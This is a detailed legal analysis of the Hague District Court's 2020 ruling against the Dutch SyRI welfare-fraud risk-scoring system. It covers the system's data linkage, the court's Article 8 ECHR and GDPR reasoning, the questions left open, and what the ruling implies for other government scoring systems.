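# What the SyRI Ruling Leaves Unsettled for Other State Systems That Score People for Fraud Risk

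## What was SyRI, and which legal rules was it tested against?

SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie (system risk indication), was a legal instrument that the Dutch government used to link records held by different public bodies and identify people and companies worth investigating for benefit, allowance or tax fraud. It had a statutory basis from January 2014. On 5 February 2020, a court in The Hague ruled that the core of that statute had no binding effect because it breached the right to respect for private life. The government did not appeal. Much of what outsiders know about the system comes from the English text of the judgment, The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), but the judges had to rely largely on what the State chose to tell them.

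### From water bills to a statute

The practice predates the law. In 2003 municipalities, benefit agencies, the tax administration and others agreed to run joint intervention teams against benefit fraud, tax fraud and illegal employment, under a national steering group, the LSI. In a 2005 project called Waterproof, officials in 65 municipalities compared water companies' consumption figures with the addresses of people on social assistance, on the theory that someone who draws the higher benefit for single people but uses very little water may be living with a partner elsewhere. The Dutch data protection authority criticised the project. The investigation service then built a closed environment, which it called the black box, where it linked records and developed risk profiles until 2010. Between 2008 and 2014 the teams carried out 160 projects. In 22 of them they used SyRI or a forerunner,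 nearly always to check addresses in a particular neighbourhood.

Parliament gave SyRI a legal basis by amending the SUWI Act, which governs the bodies that administer work and income schemes. Section 64 of the Act lets public bodies exchange data to combat fraud in general. Section 65 covers SyRI specifically, and Chapter 5a of the SUWI Decree, added in September 2014, sets out the details. Together, these provisions make up the SyRI legislation. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) reports that Parliament passed the legislation without debate and that the government largely ignored its critics.

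That second charge is slightly too harsh. Staatscourant's *Advies Raad van State inzake het ontwerpbesluit houdende regels voor fraudeaanpak* (2014) prints the advice of the Council of State, which advises the government on draft legislation, and the minister's reply. The Council objected that it was hard to think of any personal data outside the draft's list. The minister tightened the wording on health insurance and on duties to look for work, but he did not accept the main objection. Projects might have different themes, he said, so he did not want to rule out data in advance.

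The list had 17 categories:

- work, trade, tax, property, debts and pensions;
- benefits and allowances, grounds for exclusion from benefits, and education funding;
- housing, identifying details, and permits and exemptions;
- administrative fines and measures, and a person's record of complying with the law;
- civic integration duties, duties to return to work, and whether the person has health insurance.

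Some of the data categories are broader than their names suggest. In the explanatory notes to the decree, printed in Staatsblad's *Besluit van 1 september 2014 tot wijziging van het Besluit SUWI* (2014), the government counted utility and rental records as housing data, and home and vehicle ownership as property data, but it left out health records.

### One resident's records

Suppose a woman lives alone on social assistance in a Rotterdam neighbourhood. The process starts without any action by her, when two or more public bodies, such as the city and the tax administration, form an alliance and ask the Minister of Social Affairs and Employment to apply SyRI. Their request must state the project's goal, the data each body will supply, and the risk indicators and risk model they want. A risk indicator is a fact about a person that people believe makes fraud or another irregularity more likely.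 A risk model is the set of indicators, with their weights and a threshold, that turns a person's data into a flag.

Each body checked for itself whether the project needed its data and whether the intrusion was proportionate. The LSI gave advice, the minister set a start date, and a notice appeared in the Government Gazette. Cities could deliver the ministry's model letter door to door, as happened in one Rotterdam project, but no law required anyone to send it.

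Her records now go to the Inlichtingenbureau, a foundation that the ministry set up in 2001 to link data. The foundation merges the files and replaces her name, citizen service number and address with a code. A source file holds everything the alliance supplied about her, under that code, and a separate key file shows which code belongs to whom. A program checks the source file against the risk model. If the program flags her code, she is a "potential hit". The foundation then uses the key file to restore her identity and sends the data connected with the hit to the ministry. Within four weeks it must destroy any remaining project files, including those on people who were not flagged.

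The data at this stage were only pseudonymised, as Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out, although the government described the stage as anonymous analysis of encrypted data. The records normally remain the woman's personal data in law as long as somebody holds a key that links them to her.

In the second phase, analysts in a separate unit of the Social Affairs and Employment Inspectorate examine her case under her own name and judge whether she is worth investigating. The government expected false alarms because, according to the notes in the Staatsblad, any model with preset indicators can produce chance hits that have an explanation and do not point to fraud. The second phase existed to filter these out, but how the analysts did so is secret. If they clear her, the ministry has four weeks from the end of the analysis to destroy her data.

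If they do not, she becomes the subject of a risk report, a notice that a named person or company deserves investigation. The report goes to the members of the alliance that need it for their statutory work, and the police and public prosecutors can also request it. It is not a finding of fraud, and an agency cannot act against her on the report alone, but it stays in a register for two years. Nobody has to tell her that she is in the register. She may ask, but the ministry can refuse to answer while an investigation is running. The Council of State had asked about informing people afterwards, and the minister answered in the Staatscourant that this would take disproportionate effort and could reveal the method to calculating citizens.

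The agencies give feedback on the outcomes of the reports within 20 months of the project's start, and the Inspectorate's analysts can then adjust the model.

The government launched five projects under the new legislation: G.A.L.O.P. II, an address-fraud project in Rotterdam's Afrikaander neighbourhood, and neighbourhood projects in Capelle aan den IJssel, in Bloemhof and Hillesluis (Rotterdam) and in Schalkwijk (Haarlem). As far as the court was aware, all five had been carried out. In *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned*, the journalist Vervloesem (2020) counts only two that ran and three that the authorities cancelled. He also cites 2019 research by the newspaper de Volkskrant, which found that none had uncovered new fraud. Similarly, the government said in a parliamentary answer published by the Tweede Kamer (2020), the lower house, that as far as it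 could establish, no investigations had followed from the risk reports in Capelle. Rotterdam and several other municipalities had already given up on SyRI in 2019, according to Privacy First, one of the organisations that brought the case. The yield seems to have been very low, but with so few completed projects it is hard to say whether the model was poor or the agencies never followed up its risk reports.

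### Points and a cut-off

The legislation contains no description of how the model calculated anything. During the court case the State gave an outline. The model had risk indicators, links between data, and a cut-off point. Each indicator earned points, depending on the purpose of the project and on how improbable the indicator was: the rarer the circumstance, the higher the score. A case that stayed below the cut-off did not become a potential hit. If $w_i$ stands for the points attached to indicator $i$, and $x_i$ is 1 when the indicator is present and 0 when it is absent, the simplest reading of this is

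$$S = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n, \qquad \text{potential hit if } S \ge T$$

where $T$ is the cut-off.

The government published a few example indicators: a person's assets rise sharply within a year, someone on benefits pays property tax on business premises, or two claimants registered at different addresses live at the same one. It kept the real list, the points and the cut-off secret, so every number in the following table is invented, including the cut-off of 6.

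| Indicator | Points (invented) | Resident A | Resident B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low water use | 2 | yes | yes |
| Benefit for a single person, healthcare allowance for a married couple | 5 | yes | no |
| Bank account known to the tax administration but not to the municipality | 3 | no | yes |
| **Total** | | **7** | **5** |

Resident A is a potential hit and resident B is not. Suppose that A has just divorced, her allowance is still based on her old household, and her water meter is broken. Her score is still 7. (Vervloesem mentions broken meters, rainwater tanks and frugality as innocent reasons for low water use.) If the officials raise the cut-off to 8, A drops off the list, but so does any real fraudster who scores 7. Setting the cut-off therefore means choosing whether to flag more innocent people or miss more fraudsters.

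Rarity alone also does not justify giving a circumstance more points. Suppose one household in a hundred shows the allowance mismatch. If the mismatch is equally common among fraudsters and honest people, it does not help tell them apart. It is evidence of fraud only to the extent that fraudsters show it more often. The State said that it used indicators which had proved themselves in practice, so the points may have reflected such differences, but the court received nothing with which to check this. It is also unclear how the points fit with the State's other description of SyRI, a "simple decision tree". Strictly speaking, a decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no questions in which each answer determines the next question, whereas points are added together.

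Either of those could be a list of rules that officials wrote by hand. In machine learning, a computer builds the model from many old files with known outcomes, adjusting the weights until the scores match those outcomes as closely as possible. An official who decides that the allowance mismatch is worth 5 points can be asked why. If the computer set that number, the official may have no reason to give except that it fits the old files.

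A self-learning system goes further and changes its own criteria during use, without a person approving each change. The government denied that SyRI was self-learning, and the decree's feedback procedure, in which analysts revise the model after a project, does not require a self-learning system.

### The legal rules

The claimants were a coalition of civil society organisations, and a trade union joined them. They were not disputing a decision about any particular person. They attacked the legislation itself, and mainly on the strength of Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty from 1950. Its first paragraph gives everyone the right to respect for their private and family life, home and correspondence. Both sides agreed that SyRI interfered with private life, so the argument was about the second paragraph, which allows a government to interfere on three conditions:

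- The interference must be in accordance with the law. It is not enough that a statute exists: people must be able to find the rule and understand it well enough to adjust their conduct to it.
- It must serve one of the aims that the article names. One of these is the economic well-being of the country, which covers the fight against benefit fraud.
- It must be necessary in a democratic society. That takes a pressing social need, an intrusion in proportion to the aim, and no milder means that would reasonably do the job.

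SyRI failed the fair balance test, in which a court weighs a measure's aim against its intrusion and safeguards. National authorities have some latitude in striking this balance, and European judges call that latitude a margin of appreciation.

The second body of rules is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which began to apply on 25 May 2018, two months after the claimants issued their summons. Three of its principles matter for SyRI. Transparency means that a body using personal data must tell people in plain language who it is, why it wants the data, and what risks and rights come with that use. Purpose limitation means that it may collect data only for specified purposes and may not later use them in ways incompatible with those purposes. The tax administration, for instance, has the Rotterdam woman's bank details to assess her tax, and must be able to justify passing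 them on for a benefit fraud search. Data minimisation restricts the data to what the purpose requires, so her pension record should stay out of the file if it has no bearing on the suspected fraud.

The GDPR also requires an impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to people, before any data processing that is likely to put their rights at high risk. Processing that a law regulates is exempt if lawmakers already made such an assessment when they drew up the law. The Dutch government made one while designing SyRI, years before the GDPR applied, and made none for the separate projects.

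The regulation defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their economic situation, reliability or behaviour. Neither side disputed that SyRI's file linkage met this definition. The court left open whether SyRI also fell under Article 22, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing.

The Hague District Court used the GDPR's principles to interpret Article 8 of the Convention, but did not rule on whether SyRI broke any particular article of the GDPR. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius find this approach a little strange but not really troublesome. One explanation they offer is that the claimants had centred their case on Article 8.

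Article 10 of the Dutch constitution protects privacy, but the claimants could not use it to challenge Section 65 of the SUWI Act. Article 120 forbids judges to review Acts of Parliament against the constitution, on the principle that an elected parliament should make the laws rather than the courts. Under Article 94, however, statutory rules do not apply where applying them would conflict with treaty provisions that bind everyone. A Dutch judge may therefore test Section 65 against a similar right to privacy in the Convention and set it aside if they conflict. The court set aside Section 65 and Chapter 5a of the decree on this basis. Section 64, the general power to exchange data to combat fraud, stayed in force.

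## Why did the court strike down the SyRI legislation, and what did it leave undecided?

The Hague District Court accepted most of the State's case for having a system like SyRI. It struck down the legislation because the judges could not check how the system selected people, and because nobody independent reviewed the combined data before a project began. These grounds were enough to decide the case, so the court left several of the claimants' legal questions unanswered.

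### Where the court agreed with the State

The judges were not entirely clear about how strict they meant to be. In paragraph 6.43 they said they owed the legislature some restraint but would still test its rules "fully" against Article 8. In paragraph 6.73 they allowed the authorities "a certain margin of appreciation" and agreed with the State that this called for restraint. Bastiaans, Barkhuysen and Jak (2020), Dutch lawyers who annotated the ruling, see an apparent contradiction between the two passages. They also doubt the reason for restraint, because the European Court of Human Rights leaves a margin to a country as a whole, including its judges, and it does not follow that a Dutch judge must defer to the Dutch legislature.

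The court seems to have largely deferred to the legislature on why the country needed SyRI, and then examined the safeguards closely.

Both sides accepted that fighting benefit fraud serves the country's economic well-being (6.74), and the court added that the government should use new technology to fight it (6.4). The parties disputed whether there was a pressing social need. The State put social security fraud at €153 million, social assistance fraud at between €500 million and €1 billion, and the resulting damage to society at €135 million. The claimants did not contest these sums, and the court found them serious enough (6.76), though none of them is an estimate of how much SyRI could recover.

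The claimants replied that SyRI's projects had produced nothing and that the government would do better to demand more proof when people first apply for a benefit. The court answered in paragraph 6.77 that they had not shown that stricter checks on applications would make SyRI unnecessary. It also found nothing in the Strasbourg case law that obliges a government to establish beforehand that an instrument works. This rule is generous to governments, but it concerns only what they must show in advance. The court did not separately address what follows when a system has run for years and found very little, which was the claimants' actual complaint.

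The Hague court also agreed with the State that using risk profiles for supervision is not in itself contrary to Article 8 (paragraph 6.102). The State had cited rulings in which the Central Appeals Tribunal, the highest Dutch court for social security, accepted that agencies may link files to choose whom to inspect. But the agencies in those cases had exchanged a limited set of data, and objective criteria had justified their profiles, whereas SyRI covered a very wide range of data and nobody could see its criteria.

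At the hearing the State confirmed that it had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. The claimants objected that if officials look harder in one neighbourhood, they will find more there, which will then confirm its bad reputation. The court held that this choice of districts need not be disproportionate in every case (6.93). It did see a risk that SyRI would make links based on bias, for instance against people with a lower socio-economic status or an immigration background, but it did not find actual discrimination.

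The court also sided with the State on two smaller points. The claimants had called SyRI a dragnet, but the court found that the rules did not allow random collection, because the list of data categories, though long, was closed (6.50). It also refused to directly apply Strasbourg's rulings on mass interception of communications, since those deal with crime and national security (6.67).

### A case about DNA profiles

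The court did rely on one Strasbourg judgment, *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), which concerned the retention of fingerprints, cell samples and DNA profiles in Britain. The court admitted that the facts were not comparable but drew three points from the judgment.

Legislation on storing and using personal data must be clear and detailed, with minimum safeguards on matters such as how long the data are kept, who else may see them and how the authorities destroy them. How much detail the law needs depends on how serious the intrusion is (6.69–6.70).

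The Strasbourg judges had found that the quality of the British law was closely related to whether the interference was necessary, so they ruled on necessity and left the law's quality undecided. The Dutch court did the same with the SyRI legislation (6.71–6.72).

Finally, the court adopted the idea of a "special responsibility" from *S. and Marper*, under which any state "claiming a pioneer role in the development of new technologies" must take particular care to strike the right balance. The judges acknowledged that the Netherlands claimed no such role with SyRI, and SyRI did not keep anyone's DNA indefinitely. They applied the responsibility anyway (6.84), reasoning that new techniques for linking and analysing data can intrude deeply on private life, while the person concerned can hardly gauge the effect (6.85).

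This extends the special responsibility considerably, because the Dutch reasoning would cover a government that buys an ordinary scoring system and claims no pioneering role, while the Strasbourg wording might not. But the court did not turn the idea into a separate test with its own requirements. It used the idea mainly to explain why the legislature had to provide strong safeguards.

### Where the State's defence failed

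The court first set out how serious the intrusion was. It counted the wide range of data, the secret model, the lack of notice to residents, and the risk report itself, which had a significant effect on a person's private life even if no investigation followed (6.59–6.65).

The first failure was a lack of transparency, which the court called the leading principle of data protection. The legislation gave no information on which facts could justifiably point to a higher risk, what type of algorithm was used, or what method the Inspectorate's analysts used afterwards. The State gave some examples of indicators but did not explain what verifiable information they rested on. The judges also could not check the State's assurance that the Inspectorate had validated the model (6.87–6.89).

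If the Rotterdam woman on social assistance ends up in the register, she can hardly defend herself, because she does not know which facts counted against her. Even if she is left out of it, she cannot tell whether the agencies had good grounds for using her records. The court thought this mattered too, even though the government soon had to destroy such data (6.90). In its view, the right to respect for private life means that people must reasonably be able to track their personal data.

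Because of the secrecy, the court also could not tell whether the safeguards against bias were adequate. The State pointed to the second phase, in which human analysts filtered out false alarms. The judges found this insufficient because the analysts' method was also secret, nobody told the people affected how the final selection was made, and the law provided only for general supervision afterwards by the data protection authority (6.94).

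The court concluded in 6.95 that the legislation fell short because it offered neither insight into the indicators and the model nor other legal protections to make up for the secrecy. This leaves room for a model that stays at least partly secret if the law provides such protections, but the court did not describe what they would have to be.

The second failure was the lack of an independent check in advance. The court accepted that the purposes in Section 64 were specific enough, and that the legislature could choose many areas for cooperation between agencies (6.96). But it objected when it considered those purposes together with the amount of data involved. Like the Council of State before it, the court found it hard to imagine any personal data that SyRI could not use (6.98). Each agency also judged only whether its own files were necessary. The city could decide that the project needed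 the woman's housing data, and the tax administration could decide the same about her bank details, without anyone checking whether combining all of it into one picture of her life was justified. The court rejected the State's argument that these separate checks added up to a full review (6.99–6.100).

The LSI, the national steering group, could not fill the gap either. Its advice was not binding and had no explicit basis in the legislation, and its members came from agencies with an interest in catching fraud. The Inspectorate had a seat on it, could take part in a project, and analysed the flagged cases. The court could not assess whether the Inspectorate's departments were separate enough to prevent a conflict of interest, because the State had not explained this (6.101).

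Finally, the court considered the lack of an impact assessment for each project. The State argued that its one assessment of the legislation covered every project. That assessment predated the GDPR, and the court could not tell whether it met the regulation's requirements. The court also said that, given how serious the intrusion was, the State should have explained why it had not assessed each project, particularly as there had been only five (6.103–6.105).

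The objection about impact assessments seems to be the weakest of the three. In its conclusion on purpose limitation and data minimisation (6.106), the court mentioned the quantity of data and the absence of an independent review, but not the impact assessments. It also never held that the State had broken the GDPR's article on them.

### What the court ordered and what it left open

The court struck down the legislation because of several circumstances "viewed in conjunction" (paragraph 6.86), which makes the ruling difficult to apply to systems that share only some of them. The court did not decide whether a system would be lawful if the government published its indicators but still let every agency approve its own data, or if it set up a strong independent reviewer but kept the model secret.

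A lawyer challenging another system could argue that either secrecy or the lack of independent review might be enough on its own to invalidate a law, because paragraphs 6.95 and 6.106, which address them in turn, each end with a finding of insufficient safeguards. The government's lawyer would cite 6.86 and also 6.111, where the court based its decision on the legislation as a whole. The government's reading is closer to the text, though I would not expect a judge to treat complete secrecy lightly after this ruling.

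Once the legislation had failed one of Article 8's conditions, the court had no need to examine the claimants' other grounds. It left these questions open:

- **Whether the law was accessible and foreseeable (6.72).** As Bastiaans and colleagues note, judges usually take this question first. It matters because a law that is too vague fails however useful it is, and no weighing of interests can save it.
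- **Whether Article 22 of the GDPR applied (6.60).** The court held that a risk report significantly affects a person, but not whether it met the rest of the definition of an automated decision, or whether an exception applied.
- **Whether the legislation broke other specific provisions of the GDPR (6.107).** The claimants had invoked, among others, the articles on the legal basis for processing, on informing people, and on contracts with the organisation that processes the data.
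- **Whether it broke Articles 6 and 13 of the Convention (6.107).** These guarantee a fair hearing and an effective remedy, which are obvious concerns for someone who cannot find out why a system flagged her.

The court also could not establish what technology SyRI used, and it worked from the government's assurances that there was no deep learning.

The court declared that Section 65 of the SUWI Act and Chapter 5a of the SUWI Decree had no binding effect because they conflicted with Article 8. It struck down both in full, although it considered some of the choices in them compatible with the Convention (6.111). The court left Section 64 in force because it deals with data exchange against fraud in general, and the court saw no breach in it "viewed separately" (6.110). Public bodies could therefore still form alliances and share data, but not through SyRI.

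Formally, the declaration applies only to the four organisations whose claims the court admitted and the people whose interests they promote (6.112). This limit has little practical effect because one of the organisations, Privacy First, acts for all Dutch citizens.

Bastiaans and colleagues think the judges could not have done something milder, such as setting the rules aside in one particular case, because the claimants were attacking a law in the abstract and there was no particular case. They add that a civil court may rule only on what the parties have asked for. This second argument is less persuasive as a reason against ordering disclosure, because the claimants had also asked for the models from two projects, and the court considered and refused that request.

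### GDPR principles inside Article 8

The most disputed step in the court's reasoning is in paragraphs 6.37 to 6.41, where it used EU data protection principles to help interpret Article 8 of the Convention. The Convention belongs to the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU and also has members outside it. The EU has its own Charter of Fundamental Rights, which includes a right to data protection that the GDPR sets out in detail.

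The court read transparency, purpose limitation and data minimisation into Article 8 of the Convention. Its reasoning was roughly that the Convention sets a minimum. Charter rights that correspond to Convention rights have the same meaning and scope, but EU law may protect people further. Both parties' arguments implied that Article 8's minimum included the general principles of data protection, and the court saw no indication that this minimum offered less protection than those principles.

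Dommering (2020), in a note on the judgment, calls this a "curious circular reasoning". The Charter follows the Convention and may go beyond it, he argues, but the extra protection does not change what the Convention means, because the two are different legal orders. The reasoning also has a logical problem, because if EU law can give people more than the Convention's minimum, that minimum cannot already contain everything that EU law gives them. Dommering thinks the court should also have found a breach of the Charter's data protection right and of the GDPR's principles. The court had already removed one obstacle to this by setting aside a Dutch transitional rule that would have kept pending cases under the old law.

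Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius likewise think the court had the levels of protection the wrong way round. They point out that the European Court of Human Rights has not extended Article 8 to all personal data, whereas EU data protection law covers even an entry in a phone book. They also fault the court for saying that the right to private life "includes" the protection of personal data, when the two rights only partly overlap. Still, they regard these as slips in otherwise solid reasoning and suggest practical reasons for the court's method. A human right may sound more convincing than a technical regulation. The court may also have wanted to avoid a debate about the GDPR's scope, because police investigations fall under different EU rules and some fraud investigations might too.

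In *Komt een fraude-opsporingssysteem bij de rechter*, Çapkurt and Schuurmans (2021) welcome the wider reading because it gives people more protection. Article 8 requires a fair balance but gives little guidance on how to strike one, while the GDPR specifies what organisations must be able to show before they process data. The Strasbourg judges have also long used data protection principles to interpret Article 8, but they take them from the Council of Europe's 1981 data protection treaty and rarely from EU law.

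That defence is weaker for transparency. As Çapkurt and Schuurmans themselves note, the 1981 treaty contains no transparency principle, so the Dutch court had the least Strasbourg precedent for transparency, the principle it relied on most.

This probably doesn't matter much to the outcome. The court borrowed general principles rather than the GDPR's detailed rules, and *S. and Marper* already required safeguards against abuse and arbitrariness. Judges cannot easily assess those safeguards when a government shows them nothing. But the Dutch State had largely gone along with the court's reading of Article 8, and a government that contested it from the start might get further.

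### No appeal

No higher court examined these arguments. On 23 April 2020, State Secretary Tamara van Ark told parliament by letter that the government would not appeal (Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid*, 2020). She stressed that the judges had endorsed the fight against fraud and the use of new technology in it. She also gave as part of the reason for not appealing that SyRI had not proved itself efficient or effective, which was much the same point the claimants had argued unsuccessfully in court.

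No SyRI projects were running by then, and the ministry would not consider new applications. But risk-based supervision and the LSI's work would continue, and Van Ark wanted to develop a new instrument with better privacy safeguards. She also said that the meaning of the right to privacy for new technologies was not yet fully settled. An appeal might have helped settle it, but the government's decision not to appeal made the first-instance ruling final.

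## Which parts of the ruling apply to other welfare-fraud systems?

The judgment is a first-instance decision about one statute, so it does not bind courts reviewing other systems. Other judges may follow its reasoning if it convinces them. For example, the organisations that challenged the French family-benefits agency's scoring system could cite the judgment, but the French court would not have to follow it.

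### How much authority the judgment has

The claimants challenged the tax administration's supply of data under Section 64 to other alliances, outside SyRI, but The Hague District Court rejected that part of their claim because they had not substantiated it sufficiently (para. 6.114). Data matching under other laws also continued. In 2021 the Inlichtingenbureau, which had linked the files for SyRI, was still comparing municipalities' monthly lists of people on social assistance with other records under the Participation Act. It sent the municipalities a signal when it found something that might affect a benefit. Someone who loses a benefit after such a signal can appeal to the administrative courts and ultimately to the Central Appeals Tribunal, which does not have to follow a civil court's view of SyRI.

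Philip Alston, then the UN Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights, had sent the court a brief supporting the claimants, and he called the judgment a strong legal precedent for other courts. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius think his brief probably influenced the outcome, but they find few formal implications for other state fraud-detection systems, because the court ruled only on SyRI and nobody outside the government knew what technology the system used. They think a more transparent system might well survive a challenge.

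They are clearly right on the formal point. Alston's claim makes more sense as a prediction that judges elsewhere will find the reasoning useful. The court seems to have hoped for this too, because it published an English translation, which Dutch courts rarely do. The ruling also led some members of parliament to say that they should not have passed the SyRI legislation without debate.

Appelman, Ó Fathaigh and van Hoboken (2021), in *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights*, take a position between these two. They call the judgment a landmark and draw general lessons from it for automated systems in public administration, but doubt whether other courts will read the GDPR's principles into Article 8 as the Hague court did. Çapkurt and Schuurmans go further and try to turn the ruling into a framework for risk systems across Dutch administrative law.

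The doubt about the GDPR matters less than it may seem, because claimants inside the EU can invoke the regulation directly. Members of parliament asked about the municipality of Nissewaard, which was reportedly dropping a controversial method of detecting social assistance fraud. State Secretary Wiersma (2021) answered that any public body using personal data must comply with the GDPR, including its requirement that processing be transparent to the people concerned. That duty applies to Nissewaard regardless of a judge's view of the SyRI ruling.

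In Convention countries where the GDPR does not apply, a claimant would have to build the same argument from the case law of the European Court of Human Rights. Eight days after the SyRI judgment, that court decided *Gaughran v. the United Kingdom*, about a police database of photographs to which officers could apply facial recognition. Appelman and colleagues cite the court's warning that obscure state powers carry a risk of arbitrariness, especially where the technology keeps becoming more sophisticated. They also cite a 2020 recommendation in which the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers warned of a higher risk to human rights when governments use algorithms in public services that people cannot opt out of. The recommendation is not binding, but the court has used such texts to interpret the Convention. When Appelman and colleagues wrote, however, the court had not yet ruled on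 an automated decision system run by a public authority, so a claimant would still have to argue by analogy.

### Requirements that reach beyond SyRI

The court's reasoning about secrecy, the review of combined data, and validation does not depend much on how SyRI worked. Because the court weighed all the circumstances together, a system that falls short on one of these points is not automatically unlawful, but its defenders would have to explain why the shortfall does not matter.

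Paragraph 6.95 requires compensating safeguards when a model is secret. This requirement makes sense for any scoring system, because a judge who cannot see which facts count against people cannot tell whether the intrusion is proportionate to what it achieves.

The Hague District Court found the safeguards in the SyRI legislation insufficient. In paragraph 6.81 it credited the legislation with a closed list of participating bodies and data categories, pseudonymised files, a separate analysis unit, time limits on keeping data, duties of confidentiality, and evaluations. Most of these measures guard against leaks and misuse, and none lets an outsider find out whether the model picks people for good reasons. An agency that defends a secret model by pointing to its encryption and deletion schedule therefore doesn't address the court's objection. An independent expert with full access to the model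 and the power to stop its use would come much closer to meeting that objection.

Appelman and colleagues argue that the court gave secrecy a certain legitimacy by skipping the question of whether the interference was in accordance with the law. In their view, this made secrecy a defect that a government can repair with enough safeguards. Another court might decide that question first and hold that people cannot foresee how a wholly secret model will affect them, however good the reviewer is.

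SyRI is only partly comparable to the secret surveillance that the European Court of Human Rights has accepted where safeguards were strong enough, though a government would cite those cases in its defence. In the surveillance cases, as Appelman and colleagues point out, the judges knew how the system operated, but when the authorities had used it and against whom remained unknown. With SyRI, the court was not told how the system itself worked.

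The court demanded a review of the combined data (6.99–6.100) because two harmless records can reveal a lot when combined. A housing office knows who rents a flat, a water company knows that the tenant uses hardly any water, and a parking department knows that her car has a permit on the other side of town. Only the combination suggests where she spends her nights. Six bodies can pair their files in 15 ways, and separate checks of each body's files cover none of those pairs.

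The Council of State had raised a related concern in 2014. According to Çapkurt and Schuurmans, it wanted the government to "select before you collect" by choosing data in advance using objective indicators, because a project could otherwise turn into a fishing expedition. A reviewer who applied this principle would leave out any record that wasn't needed for one of the indicators.

The requirement for independent review is less general than the one on secrecy. The court objected to the separate checks given how much data SyRI could use (6.97 and 6.106). It did not say that two agencies comparing a single data field need an independent reviewer. The argument for having one gets stronger as a system combines more data.

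Last, someone outside the agency must be able to check the model's validation, which is the evidence that it picks out people who are more likely to have broken the rules. In the SyRI case, the court had only the State's assertion that the model did this.

A basic validation is not difficult to describe. Suppose a city examines 1,000 files that its model has flagged and 1,000 files drawn at random from all its benefit recipients, with equal care, and compares the results:

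$$\text{lift} = \frac{\text{share of flagged files with an irregularity}}{\text{share of random files with an irregularity}}$$

If the city finds irregularities in 200 of 1,000 flagged files and 50 of 1,000 random ones, the lift is 0.20 / 0.05 = 4, so a flagged file is four times as likely as a random one to contain a problem. If it finds 60 and 50, the lift is only 1.2. The gap is then one percentage point, with a standard error of about the same size, so chance could easily explain it. In that case, the city would be putting a thousand people under suspicion to find roughly as many irregularities as it would by choosing files at random.

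Agencies had to give feedback on SyRI's risk reports. Someone could use that feedback to count how many flags led to something, but couldn't tell without a comparison group whether random selection would have done just as well.

The ruling is less clear about who must be able to see the evidence. The court criticised the legislation itself for giving no insight into the model's validation, which suggests that the public should be able to see it. But an independent body that tested the model and published the results might count as a compensating safeguard. How much the agency must disclose is a separate question, but publishing a lift figure, at least, would not help fraudsters avoid detection.

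### What was particular to SyRI

Other parts of the judgment depend on facts that few systems share: the breadth of SyRI's data, the number of public bodies that supplied it, and the State's refusal to explain the model even to the judges.

In paragraph 6.102, The Hague District Court relied partly on the first two facts to distinguish SyRI from the limited data links that the Central Appeals Tribunal had accepted in earlier rulings, including those of December 2009 and April 2010. The court did not criticise those rulings, so an agency that uses limited data and objective criteria can cite them alongside the SyRI judgment.

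The same tribunal later decided a case that began with a data link of this kind (Centrale Raad van Beroep, 2011), though it is not one of the two rulings named in the judgment. A file comparison in a project called Waterproef, apparently the water-bill project of 2005, led investigators in Delft to a single mother on social assistance. They studied her file, asked the energy company Eneco and other organisations for information, carried out observations, questioned neighbours and took a statement from her. The city concluded that she had been living with her son's father. It withdrew more than three years of assistance, claimed back €37,758.32, and held her jointly liable for another €72,465.91 that it had paid to him.

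The tribunal found that the city had wrongly applied a legal presumption to a period before the child was born. Dutch law presumes a joint household when two people share a home and have a child together. But the other evidence led to the same result, so she still had to pay. The tribunal relied most on her own detailed statement, which was supported by the neighbours' statements and the extremely low water use at the father's address. It did not rule on whether the file comparison had been lawful.

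The data link gave the city a reason to investigate, and the city then had to prove its case with evidence that the woman could dispute. This is how selection for investigation should work, and it probably explains why courts have been fairly tolerant of limited data links. But the ruling is weak support for the links themselves, because by the time a case reaches the tribunal, the argument is usually about the evidence from the investigation. The data protection authority had also criticised the water-bill project for its record linkage.

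The tribunal can also judge only practices that people know about. Çapkurt (2024), in *Rechtsbescherming tegen bestuurlijke gegevensverwerkingen*, a thesis on legal protection against government data processing, observes that social security agencies have usually been fairly open about the role of risk profiling in their decisions, so people could contest it and administrative judges could set limits. She contrasts this with the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax administration profiled parents on a large scale without telling them, so nobody could challenge the profiling and judges set no limits to it. If she is right, the case law on limited data links offers little guidance on a system that uses equally few data but is kept secret.

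SyRI's most unusual feature is the State's refusal to inform the court, which influenced much of the judgment. A government that produced the missing evidence would get a different judgment, though not necessarily a more favourable one. The Hague court never had to say how well a model must work, because it never saw one. If another government discloses its evidence and the model finds fraud at only 1.2 times the rate of random checks (a lift of 1.2), the judge will have to decide whether intruding into thousands of people's private lives is proportionate to almost no benefit. The SyRI ruling offers very little guidance on that.

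### Two invented systems

The two hypothetical systems below together have most of the features that real systems combine in different ways. In both, officials use the result only to decide whom to investigate.

| | SyRI | City system | Six-agency system |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Data** | Up to 17 categories | The city's own benefit files | Records from six agencies |
| **Indicators** | Secret | Twelve, all published | Secret |
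| **Weights and cut-off** | Secret | Not published | Secret |
| **Who checks that the data are necessary** | Each body, for its own files | The city | Each agency, for its own files |
| **Result** | Risk report, kept for up to two years | Letter asking for documents | List of names for investigators |

#### The city with twelve indicators

A Dutch court would be unlikely to strike down the city system for the reasons the Hague court gave in the SyRI ruling. The city does not combine files from other bodies, so its own check covers all the data, and residents can read which facts count. The case resembles the limited data exchanges the Central Appeals Tribunal accepted, and the Hague court did not object in principle to risk profiles.

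The city could still lose on other grounds. In paragraph 6.95, the court asks for insight into the indicators and the model, but the city has published only the indicators. A resident who reads the list knows that a recent change of address counts against her, but not whether it is a minor factor or enough by itself to produce a letter. It is unclear whether a court would require the city to disclose each indicator's weight. Article 8 requires less detail when the intrusion is smaller, and a letter asking for bank statements intrudes less than two years in a secret register.

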